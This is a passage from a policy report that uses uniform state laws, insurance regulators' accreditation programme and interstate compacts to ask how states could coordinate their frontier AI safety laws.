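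The Uniform Law Commission's draft privacy act was also less familiar than Virginia's law, which gives consumers rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale. The uniform act had no right of deletion, and it let companies use data without consent for purposes compatible with what people would expect. No state enacted the uniform act, but by 2025 about twenty states had broad privacy laws, most of them based on Virginia's.

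The failed act would have let a company comply by following another jurisdiction's privacy law, if the state's attorney general found that law at least as protective. The frontier AI laws have no comparable provision.

Copying another state's privacy law was quicker, but the copies soon differed. States changed which companies their laws covered and how long companies had to fix violations before facing penalties. Connecticut later added rules on health data and children, and Maryland put stricter limits on what data companies may collect. A company can use one privacy programme for most of these states, but it still needs someone to track the exceptions.

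*Uniform Law and Its Impact on National Laws* (Maxeiner 2009) treats imitation of a leading state as an ordinary way for American states to align their laws, alongside uniform and model acts. Imitation can work better than a uniform act. *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity* (Kobayashi and Ribstein 1995) found that when states began to allow limited liability companies, a popular form of business, their statutes became substantially similar without central direction. The Uniform Law Commission then issued a uniform act for these companies, but few states adopted it. According to Kobayashi and Ribstein's 1999 article, a rival model law from the American Bar Association produced more uniformity.

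So California's frontier AI law has spread in an ordinary way. The two copies so far are closer to its text than many state privacy laws are to Virginia's, though with only two copies, the text has had fewer chances to change.

### Which acts states adopt

The number of states that adopt a uniform act varies widely. The examples in the table were chosen to show this range and are not a representative sample.

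| Act | Approved | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiable Instruments Law | 1896 | Every state |
| Business Corporation Act | 1928 | Three states, and part of it in a fourth |
| Uniform Commercial Code | 1951 | 49 states by 1968 |
| Uniform Probate Code | 1969 | At least 18 jurisdictions by 2015, some only in part |
| Uniform Trade Secrets Act | 1979 | 52 jurisdictions |
| Revised Uniform Partnership Act | 1997 | About 40 jurisdictions by 2015 |
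| Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act | 1999 | Two states |
| Uniform Personal Data Protection Act | 2021 | None |

In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) judged whether the benefits of uniformity would exceed the costs for each of the Commission's proposals, then compared those judgements with the states' adoption decisions. States tended to adopt the acts for which the benefits were greater. But the Commission also proposed many acts for which they were not, and the Commission's influence led states to enact some of them.

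*The non-uniformity of uniform laws*, a later article by Kobayashi, explains that uniformity is most valuable when several states' laws may apply to the same conduct, nobody can tell in advance which will, and the parties cannot easily settle the question by contract, as with accidents and short-term sales. It is least valuable for large or long-term deals, where the parties can name the state whose law they want. The 1996 study also found that states with limited legislative resources adopted more of the Commission's acts, perhaps because they needed the drafting help. It found too that "model" acts, which the Commission does not push states to adopt uniformly, did worse than "uniform" ones.

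The study shows that adoption fits an economic pattern, but the pattern depends on the researchers' own judgment of which acts deserved uniformity. Their finding that states often do well to adopt uniform acts is more persuasive because they favour letting companies choose among competing state laws.

By this standard, frontier AI is a fairly good candidate for a uniform law. A developer cannot use a contract to choose Nevada's safety law over California's, and it has to deal with every state that legislates. But a uniform frontier AI act would benefit far fewer parties than the Code, which saves millions of traders from checking unfamiliar laws. The act would only save a handful of rich companies some legal work. Kobayashi and Ribstein also argued in 1999 that uniformity is risky when technology changes quickly, because it can fix a rule in place before anyone knows how well it works.

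Another critique concerns the quality of the Commission's drafts. In 1995 the law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott published a formal model of the Commission and the Institute, which they called private legislatures. Most members who vote on a draft are not experts in its subject, and they depend on information from committees and lobbyists. Schwartz restates the model's predictions in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*. The model predicts that such a body will tend to reject serious reform. It also predicts that the body will write precise rules when a single interest group lobbies it, and will otherwise adopt vague standards or fail to agree.

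Parts of the Code fit these predictions. Banks and finance companies had the most influence over the articles on cheques and secured loans, which contain clear rules that suit them. No group dominated the article on sales, which relies on terms such as "good faith" and "reasonableness". The Commission's drafting committees meet around the country, which may add to the imbalance because poorly funded groups struggle to pay for the travel.

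Vague drafting can also be a sensible choice, as the reply *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms* argues. A standard lets courts fill in details that drafters could not foresee. With AI, a precise list of required tests could be out of date before a second state enacted it.

If the model is right, the result of a frontier AI project would depend on whether the developers agreed. If they did, they could expect precise rules that suited them. But Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides over Massachusetts, and safety groups would also send observers. The project would most likely produce something close to the current laws, which leave most of the substance to developers. Three legislatures have already enacted that text, so the Commission would add little by proposing it again, except a way to keep the states' versions aligned.

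### Comments, courts and the meaning of one text

Each state's courts have the final say on that state's law, and no national court reconciles their interpretations. The Commission tries to guide them with official comments that explain each section. Many uniform acts also require courts to consider the need for uniformity. Iowa's commissioners are responsible for promoting "uniform judicial interpretation", according to a bill from the Iowa Legislature.

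The Code also has a permanent editorial board, with members from both sponsors, that meets twice a year, recommends revisions and publishes commentaries on particular problems. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a fast-track committee on cheque and wire fraud that will consider whether to change the Code's text, its comments or the board's commentaries. Changing the text requires a vote in every legislature, but the sponsors can issue comments and commentaries themselves, so these are the quickest way to update the Code's meaning.

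Comments are also weaker, because they are guidance that a court can disregard. Kobayashi and Ribstein complain that drafters who cannot agree on a controversial point sometimes put it in the comments, whose authority is doubtful.

Judges can disagree about the same text, as they did in the shrinkwrap cases. ProCD sold consumers a cheap version of its database of telephone listings under a licence, inside the box, that banned commercial use. Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings on a website for a fee. The trial court held that terms inside the box did not bind him under Wisconsin's version of the Code, but in 1996 the appeals court held that they did. In an earlier case, *Step-Saver v. Wyse*, another federal court had refused to enforce a software licence between two businesses. Kobayashi and Ribstein think the different facts explain the different results, but other scholars saw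 *ProCD* as a departure from the Code and earlier decisions.

Disagreements over frontier AI law would be harder to notice, because disputes with so few companies may end in a settlement or a private letter from an agency. Official comments could still help, for instance by specifying exactly when the 72 hours for reporting an incident begin. But an agency that interpreted the law differently could keep applying its own interpretation until a developer was willing to go to court.

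### The prospects for a uniform frontier AI act

The Commission has no project on frontier AI developers. Its closest work is a study committee, formed in September 2023, on the use of AI by state governments. The committee's assignment, as reproduced by the trade association CDIA, covers procurement, audits, bias and appeals when agencies use AI tools. The Uniform Law Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI* (2024), a memorandum the committee received in April 2024, sorted state measures into procurement rules, procedural safeguards and laws for particular contexts. Two years later, the Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* still listed the group as studying whether an act was needed.

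The Commission's other work relates only slightly to AI. A study committee is looking at data from devices that read brain activity, and a drafting committee on pornographic deepfakes was inactive in May 2026. The new projects announced in February 2026 included deed fraud and the custody of pets after divorce. None of the four acts the Commission approved in July was about AI, according to Stradley's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026).

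The Commission might also think the subject too divisive. It avoids topics where political differences make wide enactment unlikely, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Uniform Law Commission* (2021). The unanimous vote in the Illinois House suggests that transparency rules could win support across party lines in some states. Mandatory outside evaluations would be more divisive, given the dispute in Massachusetts.

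Even if the Commission skipped the study stage and appointed a drafting committee in early 2027, the two-year minimum would put approval no earlier than the annual meeting in mid-2029, and most legislatures could not act until 2030. A year of study would delay both dates by a year. By mid-2029, California's Department of Technology will have advised on the definitions three times, and the New York and Illinois agencies will have started giving their own advice.

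Fewer states would probably adopt a uniform AI safety act than adopted the Uniform Commercial Code. Legislators in states with no frontier developers would have little reason to spend time on it, and a state that adopted it late would not suffer as it would have with Article 9. But wide adoption matters less here, and most of the benefit would follow if California, New York and Illinois replaced their laws with the uniform text.

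Keeping the text the same across states would be harder. Each of the three states would have to give up some of its own provisions, such as Illinois's audit requirement or California's stronger whistleblower remedies, or persuade the others to accept them. States usually adopt a uniform act to fill a gap or replace an old law, but these legislatures would be replacing laws only a few years old that their governors had signed with some pride.

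A uniform act would help most by getting states to apply their laws consistently. The three states' existing laws share definitions of a critical safety incident and a catastrophic risk, but nobody interprets them for all three states. Official comments could explain these definitions, and an editorial board like the Uniform Commercial Code's could update that guidance without new legislation if the agencies agreed to follow it.

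The weakest point of uniform laws is updating them. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is law in 52 jurisdictions, but it had gone 40 years without an update when the Uniform Law Commission appointed a drafting committee in July 2025 (*New ULC Study and Drafting Committees*, 2025). Long gaps between updates are less of a problem for trade secret law than for a computing power threshold. A frontier AI act would need to let agencies set such thresholds, and the states would then have to coordinate the agencies.

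A narrower act might suit the Commission better. The Uniform Law Commission's *ULC 2024 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2024) lists the Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act, which the Commission approved that year. Companies planning a large merger already file a notice with the federal government, and the act requires them to send a copy to the attorney general of an enacting state where they have their headquarters or substantial sales. The act doesn't change the substance of merger law. Washington and Colorado enacted it within a year. A similar act for AI could set one form, one deadline and one set of confidentiality rules for incident reports, while each state set its own rules on audits and fines.

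## How insurance regulators enforce common standards through accreditation

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, reviews every state's insurance department. When a department fails, insurers based in that state can face repeat examinations in the other states where they sell. The Uniform Law Commission, by contrast, cannot penalise a state that ignores its acts and does not check how state agencies apply them.

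### Why insurance stayed with the states

Insurers once wanted federal regulation because they expected it to be weaker than state regulation. In the 1860s, as Randall recounts in *Insurance Regulation in the United States* (1999), several New York companies set up a test case. They hired Samuel Paul as their agent in Virginia and refused to deposit the bond the state required. Virginia convicted Paul of selling policies without a licence, and the industry took the case to the Supreme Court. In *Paul v. Virginia*, the Court ruled against the industry, holding that insurance was not interstate commerce and was therefore for the states to regulate. State commissioners founded the NAIC in 1871 because they thought their rules needed to be uniform.

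The Court reversed itself in 1944, when it ruled in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, a price-fixing case against fire insurers, that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce. Federal antitrust law therefore applied, and Congress could regulate the rest of the business.

Congress gave most of that power back to the states within a year. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute overrides a state law regulating insurance only if the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. Federal antitrust law applies only to the extent that states leave the business unregulated.

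The McCarran-Ferguson Act reverses the usual rule of preemption for insurance, but state control still depends on this federal law, which Congress could repeal. State AI laws have no equivalent protection. A federal statute on cybersecurity, for example, could displace part of them without mentioning AI. McCarran-Ferguson also shields state insurance laws from most claims that they burden interstate commerce, but companies can still bring such claims against state AI laws.

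### How a model law becomes a requirement

The members of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) are the heads of the insurance departments in the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. The NAIC has no legal authority over them. For a long time, its main product was the model law, which a state could adopt, change or ignore.

Regulators who want a new model law must first get permission to write it. Under rules the NAIC adopted in 2007, the subject must call for a uniform national standard, and members must commit staff and money to promoting it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Changes Model Law Policy* (2007). Regulators then write the draft with NAIC staff and hold public meetings with industry and consumer groups. They have one year plus one national meeting to finish, according to the NAIC's *Model Laws*. Two-thirds of the responsible committee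 must approve the draft, followed by two-thirds of the full membership. The process is quicker than the Uniform Law Commission's, which takes at least two years.

The NAIC used to approve model laws by a simple majority. It raised the threshold because legislatures often ignored the model laws it approved. The change did not fully solve the problem, because commissioners do not vote in the legislature. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Considers What a Vote Really Means* (2008) reported that commissioners could not agree on what they were promising when they voted for a model law.

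Accreditation gave state legislatures a reason to adopt common standards. Between 1986 and 1992, 276 American insurance companies became insolvent, according to *Insurance Regulation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office. A congressional inquiry into the failures began in May 1988. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) started designing an accreditation programme that September and published its standards in June 1989. In February 1990 Representative John Dingell released a report on the failures, *Failed Promises*, which highlighted the weaknesses of state regulation and increased speculation that the federal government would take over insurance regulation. Four months later the NAIC adopted the formal certification programme.

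The commissioners acted under a threat to their own jobs. The NAIC still calls accreditation a "key defense against federal intrusion" in a brief on the programme.

### What the standards require

The standards cover solvency, meaning an insurer's ability to pay its claims, and apply to insurers that operate in more than one state. The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) divides them into four parts. Part A lists 22 subjects on which a state needs legal authority, including minimum capital, independent audits and the handling of failed companies. For most of these subjects, the state must have the NAIC's model or something "substantially similar". Part B covers the state insurance department's work, such as whether it has enough qualified staff and examines insurers on time. Part C covers training and qualifications. Part D covers the licensing of new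 insurers and changes in insurers' ownership.

A review starts with the department's self-evaluation, and NAIC lawyers check the state's statutes. A team of three to eight people then visits for three to five days. The NAIC pays the team, which should include at least one former senior regulator with no stake in the result. The team reads examination files, interviews staff and writes a report. A committee of commissioners decides the outcome in private, and it can put a department on probation, suspend its accreditation or revoke it. Each department has a full review every five years and a shorter one every year.

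### The penalty for losing accreditation

Every insurer has a home state, which charters it and takes the lead in supervising its finances. Other states license the insurer to sell there and can examine it too. NAIC's *Model Law on Examinations* (1999) requires a state to examine every insurer it licenses at least once every five years. An insurer licensed in forty states could therefore face forty examinations in that time.

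The model law lets a state accept the report from an insurer's home state instead of examining the insurer itself. Since 1 January 1994, it has allowed this only if the home state's department was accredited at the time of the examination, or if examiners from an accredited department supervised or took part in it.

Other states rely on the home state because an insurer's solvency is the same whichever state examines it, so a second competent examination would mostly repeat the first. Their remaining worry is that the home state examined the insurer badly, which accreditation is meant to address.

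When a state is not accredited, the penalty falls by design on its insurers, even though the legislature or the insurance department is at fault. In GAO testimony titled *Insurance Regulation*, Fogel (1993) told Congress that the NAIC expected insurers to lobby their home states for accreditation to avoid the cost of multiple examinations. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report* (1993) warned the state's senators that accredited states might re-examine insurers from a non-accredited state or refuse to let them sell at all.

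### New York stays out for sixteen years

New York was one of the first two states to win accreditation, in December 1990. The NAIC suspended the state's accreditation in March 1993 because the legislature had declined to pass laws the programme required. New York regained it only in September 2009, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Earns Accreditation by Insurance Commissioners' Group* (2009).

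The penalty was probably tolerable for New York. Some of the country's largest life insurers are based there, and other states had good reason to keep those companies in their markets. The model law also let those states accept a New York examination if accredited examiners took part. A small state whose insurers depend on customers elsewhere has less bargaining power.

Most states joined quickly anyway. The NAIC had accredited 19 states by the spring of 1993 and 47, along with the District of Columbia, by August 2001. By January 2026, all fifty states, the District, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands were accredited.

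The accreditation penalty gave states a reason to adopt a model regulation that few had adopted on their own. In 1991 the NAIC adopted the regulation, which covers actuarial opinions, in which a specialist certifies that an insurer has set aside enough money for future claims. Two years later, only six of 51 jurisdictions had adopted it or something similar, and 42 had no rule on the subject. It is now part of the accreditation standards, so every accredited department must have it or a substantially similar rule. Adoption of models outside the standards, such as the one on data security, still depends on each legislature's interest.

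Insurance departments also employed more financial analysts, up from 165 in 1990 to 471 in 2000. Insolvencies fell to 109 between 1993 and 2000. The GAO thought several factors probably contributed to the fall, so accreditation was probably not the only cause.

### "Substantially similar" laws

Although adoption was nearly universal, Fogel reported that every accredited state's laws varied from the NAIC's models, and that the NAIC usually had no criteria for deciding which variations were acceptable.

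The dispute over dividends was the clearest case. A parent company can drain an insurer by making it pay large dividends, and regulators said this had happened before the insurance group Baldwin-United failed. The NAIC's model law therefore requires a commissioner's approval for unusually large dividends. The original rule for life insurers required approval for dividends above the greater of 10 percent of the insurer's surplus or its annual gain from operations. In 1986 the NAIC changed "greater" to "lesser". For an insurer with a surplus of $1 billion and a gain of $300 million, this lowered the threshold from $300 million to $100 million.

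In October 1991 the NAIC required states to adopt the new wording exactly. After insurers, legislators and some regulators protested, it accepted eight alternatives. Six states that already had the strict rule then adopted looser wording or considered doing so. The NAIC said that its first position had been too rigid and that the alternatives left regulators with as much control. But its own staff had pointed out that the looser wording could let insurers pay out large amounts of capital by inflating their income.

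Similar disputes would arise in a frontier AI programme. For example, two states could both require "independent" audits, but only one might let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Someone would have to decide whether those rules were substantially similar, preferably before a large company had a stake in the decision.

### How a failing department can pass

To accredit a state, the NAIC also has to judge whether its insurance department does its work well, which is harder than comparing statutes. Between 1991 and 1999, the financier Martin Frankel secretly bought seven insurance companies through a trust and took their assets, about $200 million in all. Four of the companies were in Tennessee and Mississippi, which the NAIC accredited in 1994, when the fraud was already under way.

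The fraud became public in 1999, and reviewers visited Tennessee in February 2000. They scored the department out of five on each standard and averaged the scores within each group. Tennessee got 4.24 for reporting serious findings about insurers but 1.54 for acting on them. Its average for financial analysis was 2.98, just below the pass mark of 3.0. The NAIC suspended Tennessee's accreditation in March and restored it in September. Mississippi kept its accreditation after reviewers read the file of one of the looted companies and noted "no serious failing".

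GAO faulted the accreditation review method because reviewers gave every standard the same weight, so good scheduling could make up for poor supervision, and because they spent a week or less on site regardless of the department's size. Tennessee's state auditors spent about a year on that state's insurance department and found much more than the accreditation reviewers had. The commissioners also had a conflict of interest, since they wrote the standards, ran the departments under review and judged the results. By July 2001 the NAIC had considered 99 reviews, and only two had led to suspensions.

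The NAIC answered that no system can guarantee the immediate detection of deliberate fraud, and that one case is weak evidence of a department's overall performance. The first point is fair, but this fraud lasted almost eight years despite warning signs in documents that regulators had. The NAIC did act on some of the criticism. Frankel had entered the industry as a buyer of insurance companies, and the programme had not tested how well departments vetted such buyers, but Part D now covers this.

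### Sales practices and captive insurers

Accreditation has never covered market conduct regulation, the supervision of how insurers sell policies and treat customers, which stayed uneven. In 2003 the GAO found no generally accepted standards for this work, so each state decided how to do it (Brostoff, *GAO Says NAIC Lacks Conduct Review Standards*, 2003). Financial Planning's *Uniform Insurance Oversight Needed, GAO Says* reported that, apart from California and Ohio, the states the GAO studied had examined fewer than 2 percent of their licensed companies in 2001. At that rate, some states would have needed more than a century to examine them all. GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (2003) recommended common standards and a mechanism to encourage states to adopt them.

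The same commissioners and association were responsible for supervising both solvency and market conduct, but market conduct had no accreditation and no penalty. This makes it a useful but imperfect comparison, because states may differ more about consumer protection than about solvency.

Captive reinsurance was a different kind of failure, in which states found business that the standards did not cover. In 2000 the NAIC adopted a model regulation that required life insurers to hold much larger reserves against new term-life policies. Two years later South Carolina began allowing life insurers to create captives, affiliated companies that take over some of the insurer's obligations. Captives needed far less capital, so the corporate group could hold smaller reserves.

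Koijen and Yogo (2013) found in *Shadow Insurance* that obligations transferred to affiliates of this kind grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. The insurers that used them had about half the market, and by 2012 they were transferring 25 cents of every dollar they insured, up from 2 cents. Metropolitan Life in New York had transferred a net $39.1 billion, nearly three times its capital and surplus, mostly within its corporate group.

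States competed to host captives because captives brought jobs and tax revenue. The host state also took little of the risk. If a captive failed, its obligations returned to the insurer that had sold the policies. If that insurer failed too, the obligations passed to the guaranty funds of the states where it had sold them. Regulators in those states could not see the captive's accounts because they were confidential.

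Captives had some benefits. The old rules required larger reserves than insurers were likely to need, and Koijen and Yogo estimated that using captives cut life insurance prices by 10 percent at the average insurer that used them. But they also estimated that counting the obligations hidden in captives made that insurer's chance of default within ten years 3.5 times as high, a figure that depends on assumptions about the captives' finances.

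The NAIC extended its accreditation standards to captives that reinsure these policies. The change took effect in January 2016, fourteen years after South Carolina's law, and exempted policies that insurers had issued before 2015 and reinsured by the end of 2014.

### Updating the rules, and who gets to do it

A new law takes at least four years to become an accreditation requirement. The NAIC discusses it for a year, invites comment for another, and votes in the third. States then have two years to comply. Each vote requires a 60 percent majority. Insurers sometimes resist new requirements. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Accreditation Process Under Debate* (2007) describes industry objections to adding model laws on failed insurers and on audits, both of which are now in the standards.

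Accredited states must require insurers to follow the NAIC's accounting manual, including every later revision that the accreditation committee adopts. The NAIC can therefore change what insurers report without a waiting period or new legislation in fifty states. State frontier AI laws could similarly refer to a shared technical manual for the details of incident reports or safety tests.

Critics object that accreditation lets the NAIC, a private association, make public law. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz has argued that states that automatically adopt the NAIC's revisions hand over legislative power in a way that state constitutions may forbid. Randall wrote that the NAIC had come to resemble a federal agency in many ways, and criticised its dependence on industry money and companies' access to its work. She concluded that state regulation made sense only if the states substantially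 changed the NAIC's role.

The NAIC replies that it develops its standards in a transparent process with wide support among commissioners, who each answer to the public in their own state. This defense fits how the NAIC writes standards better than how it judges whether states meet them. In 1993 it kept the GAO out of its accreditation decisions and said that no minutes existed for several of the meetings, including the one where it suspended New York's accreditation. The NAIC argues that closed sessions protect confidential information about departments and insurers, which is a good reason to withhold some details but a weak one for keeping no minutes.

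### The bulletin on insurers' use of AI

Commissioners can act much faster when they do not need legislation. In 2023 regulators from 15 states wrote a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, publishing three drafts for comment before the NAIC's autumn meeting, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*. The bulletin tells insurers how the commissioner expects them to follow existing law when they use AI, for example in pricing policies or handling claims, and asks them to keep a written programme for managing the risks, but it creates no new law.

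The NAIC adopted the bulletin on 4 December 2023. Alaska issued it within two months, and 19 other states and the District of Columbia had done the same by the end of 2024. Adoption then slowed, with three more states following in early 2025 and Hawaii that December. On 1 May 2026 the NAIC listed 24 states and the District. California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance, and all except New York's were older than the bulletin.

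The text of the NAIC model bulletin stayed almost the same from state to state, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025). It is unclear whether states apply it the same way. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) saw no sign of significant enforcement by May 2025.

Twenty-one jurisdictions adopted the bulletin in thirteen months, which is faster than states usually adopt uniform laws. But the bulletin requires little of a state, and with no penalty for staying out, adoption stalled at about half. Two of the three states with frontier AI laws, California and New York, kept their own insurance rules. The agencies that administer the frontier laws could still use the same method for narrow questions, such as when the period for reporting an incident begins.

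### What could serve as a penalty in frontier AI

No state examines a frontier developer on behalf of the others, so if a state agency lost accreditation today, its local companies would face no extra costs. The nearest equivalent to such an examination will be Illinois's third-party audit, which begins in 2028. If New York or Massachusetts added its own audit, developers would have to pay for several reviews of much the same practices. Each state could then offer to accept another's audit if an accredited agency supervised it.

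Exempting AI companies from duplicate audits only if an accredited state has audited them would closely copy the insurance penalty. A model's dangerous capabilities, like an insurer's solvency, are the same whichever state examines them, so one state's audit could serve the others. But states can only withdraw a privilege that companies already value, and with only one state requiring audits, companies have no duplicate audits to avoid. Several states would first have to require audits, or credibly threaten to.

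States could more easily arrange to accept one another's filings. If they extended their federal-equivalence clauses to one another's laws, they could use accreditation to decide which laws qualify. But a developer that lost this benefit would only have to send a few more documents, so a company with over $500 million in revenue would be unlikely to lobby a governor about it.

Geography is also a problem, because insurers are spread around the country but many frontier developers are in California. Nearly every legislature hears from local insurers that want the state to keep its accreditation. If states relied on a developer's home state for supervision, California's agency would do most of the supervising, and the other states would have to be willing to reject its work if it was poor. New York spent sixteen years outside the insurance programme, which suggests that a large state can tolerate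 such a rejection. Letting developers choose their supervising state would be worse, because states could compete for them by setting weaker requirements, as they did for captive insurers.

States could also penalize the agency itself by sharing confidential incident reports and audit files only with agencies that meet common standards for security and staff. New York's frontier AI office would find this familiar because its parent department regulates the state's insurers and already goes through NAIC reviews. An agency would have a reason to qualify only if it wanted to know about incidents elsewhere. States should still share urgent warnings with agencies that do not qualify, since Frankel's fraud spread partly because regulators failed to alert one another.

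Congress could impose the strongest penalty. Randall notes that Congress cannot order states to regulate but can attach conditions to federal money or to preemption. A federal law could let states enforce frontier AI rules only while their agencies held accreditation. Even California would have to take that condition seriously. But if Congress passed a frontier AI law, it might prefer to replace the states' rules altogether.

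## Interstate compacts and the limits of their authority

States can also bind themselves to one another through an interstate compact, a contract that each member enacts as a statute. A compact can create a joint agency that writes rules and applies them for every member. More than 200 compacts exist, and the average state belongs to at least 25, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement*, a guide from one such agency, the Insurance Compact. Most early compacts settled boundaries, but since the 1920s states have also used them to share rivers, run ports and dispose of radioactive waste, as the Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Compacts* (2022) recounts.

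States first agree on a compact's text, which can set how many states must enact it before it takes effect. The Multistate Tax Compact, for instance, took effect in 1967 once seven states had enacted it. States often amend uniform acts, but they have less freedom to amend a compact they have joined, because the Constitution bars states from passing laws that impair contracts and the Supreme Court has applied that rule to compacts.

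### When Congress must consent

Under the Constitution, a state needs the consent of Congress to enter "any Agreement or Compact with another State". In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a literal reading of this clause, which would require Congress to approve even the smallest arrangement between neighbouring states. The two states had agreed on their boundary in 1803, and Virginia later asked the Court to cancel the agreement because Congress had not expressly consented to it.

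Justice Stephen Field gave examples of agreements that could not concern the national government, such as Massachusetts arranging to send its exhibits to the Chicago World's Fair along New York's Erie Canal. He wrote that the clause applied only to combinations that increased the states' political power and might encroach on federal supremacy. Field also found that Congress had consented to the boundary by implication, because it had used the agreed line for many years when drawing judicial, tax and election districts.

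The U.S. Supreme Court applied Field's test to a harder case in *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). States had written the tax compact while Congress was considering national rules for taxing interstate businesses, and their joint commission audited companies on behalf of member states. Supporters had repeatedly introduced bills asking Congress to consent to the compact, but none had passed. U.S. Steel and other companies facing audits argued that the compact was void without that consent.

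The Court upheld the compact by seven votes to two. The test concerned the states' power relative to the federal government, so any bargaining power they might gain over companies by acting together did not count against the compact. The commission gave its members no powers they lacked on their own. Each state could ignore the commission's regulations, which were only advisory, and could leave at any time. Four states left while the case was under way.

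A frontier AI compact with the same features would probably not need congressional consent either. This is less certain if the compact's commission could make rules that bind member states, because the majority upheld the tax compact partly on the ground that states were free to reject its commission's rules.

States that only copy one another's laws do not need Congress's consent. In a 1985 case about matching bank laws in Massachusetts and Connecticut, the Court looked for four signs of a compact: a joint body, action by one state that depends on action by others, limits on a state's freedom to change its law, and reciprocal obligations. The three frontier AI laws have none of these features. If the states amended their laws to accept compliance with one another's rules, consent would probably remain unnecessary because each legislature could still repeal its amendment.

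### What consent changes

When Congress consents to a compact on a subject it could legislate on, the compact becomes federal law. The Law Library of Congress traces this rule to *Cuyler v. Adams*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision. Rules issued by the compact's joint agency can then override conflicting state statutes. The Supreme Court also has the final say on what the compact means, whereas no single court has the final say on what a uniform act means.

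Congressional consent can even protect a compact from a member state's own courts. West Virginia's highest court held that the state had unlawfully handed its police power to a commission on Ohio River pollution. In 1951 the US Supreme Court reversed that decision and rejected the state court's reading of West Virginia's constitution.

A compact can be valid without congressional consent, but it then lacks the force of federal law. A state court may decide how much power the legislature was allowed to delegate, an issue that proved important for insurance regulators in Colorado.

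### One insurance filing for many states

The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission, known as the Insurance Compact, reviews life insurance, annuity, disability income and long-term care insurance products. Without it, an insurer must file a new policy in each state where it wants to sell. After 1999, state regulators feared that Congress would take over product review if they did not speed it up. Colorado joined the compact in 2004. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that the compact had the 26 members it needed to operate by May 2006. The commission received its first filings in June 2007.

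Suppose an insurer wants to sell a new term life policy, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, in forty member states. It writes the policy to fit the uniform standard for that product, one of more than 116 that the members have adopted. It registers with the commission for an annual fee and submits the policy once, through the NAIC's electronic filing system. The commission's reviewers compare the policy with the standard, and an actuary checks it if necessary. If they approve it, the insurer can sell it in all forty states, provided none has opted out of the standard. The insurer also pays each state's usual filing fee, so the states do not lose that income.

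The Insurance Compact needs a two-thirds vote to adopt or amend a standard, after several months for comment. A state that objects then has ten business days to request a stay while it pursues an opt-out, according to the compact's *Briefing Sheet on Implied Congressional Consent*. The state's legislature can also opt out later or leave the compact. In 2025 Oregon opted out of the standards for one kind of annuity, while Arizona passed a law to opt in to those for long-term care insurance.

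The Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report* lists 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as members. The four states outside it are Florida, South Carolina, California and New York, and the last two are among the three states with frontier AI laws. By the end of 2025 the commission had approved 15,770 products, which would otherwise have required about 559,600 state filings, or roughly 35 each. It received 1,120 main filings that year. The 291 registered companies accounted for 85 percent of national premiums for these kinds of insurance. Insurers use the commission voluntarily, so their participation is good evidence that it saves them trouble.

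Approval can be quick. The Insurance Compact's *Seven Years Expedited Review* gives an average of 11.5 business days for expedited filings in 2026, down from 15 in the previous two years. But only some products qualify, and in 2025 the commission closed the queue at times when complex annuity filings piled up and it was short of an actuary.

The Insurance Compact applies standards more consistently than a uniform act or accreditation does because one office of about twenty people reviews each policy for every participating state. Members can also update a standard without going back to their legislatures. Colorado's highest court objected to this feature.

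### Colorado's court rejects a standard

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020) concerned a $500,000 life insurance policy that Amica issued to Martin Fisher in January 2014. The policy did not cover suicide in its first two years, the longest exclusion the commission's standard allowed, but a Colorado statute allowed insurers to exclude suicide only in the first year. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, in the policy's second year, and Amica refused to pay Michael Wertz, the beneficiary.

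Amica asked a federal court to confirm that the commission's standard overrode the state statute, and the trial court ruled for Amica. Wertz appealed, and the appeals court asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the state legislature could let an interstate commission approve policies under a standard that differed from state statute. All seven justices agreed that it could not.

Under Colorado's constitution, only the legislature can make law. It can let an agency work out the details, as it did when it told a liquor regulator to write reasonable rules on listed subjects, but it cannot let one override a statute. The compact gave the commission's standards the force of law in Colorado, and the justices held that a two-year exclusion would override the one-year limit. It made no difference that Colorado's insurance commissioner sat on the commission and might have voted for the standard.

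Amica argued that the legislature kept control because it could opt out. The justices replied that an opt-out would apply only to the future and would leave the unlawful standard in force until legislators acted. They also doubted that the opt-out worked in practice, since a standard could take effect while the legislature was out of session.

Amica's other main argument was that courts had let compact rules override state law before. The justices answered that Congress had approved the compact in every case Amica cited, so federal law had overridden state law. They limited their decision to compacts that Congress had not approved.

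In *Interstate Insurance Compact Dealt Blow in Colorado Decision* (2020), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs called the ruling a "stunning setback for state insurance regulation". Folker (2020), in *Supreme Court Issues Life Insurance Opinion*, quoted Timothy Garvey, who had filed a brief for Colorado's trial lawyers and viewed the ruling more favourably. Garvey was proud that the justices had protected policyholders even over a "relatively minor and obscure rule". The decision binds only Colorado, but other states also limit what a legislature can delegate. The court's reasoning applies to any standard that conflicts with a member state's statute.

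### The search for consent after the fact

The commission had never claimed to have Congress's consent. The compact's drafters thought consent unnecessary because the McCarran-Ferguson Act had left insurance to the states. This resolved whether the compact was valid, but not whether its standards could override a state statute.

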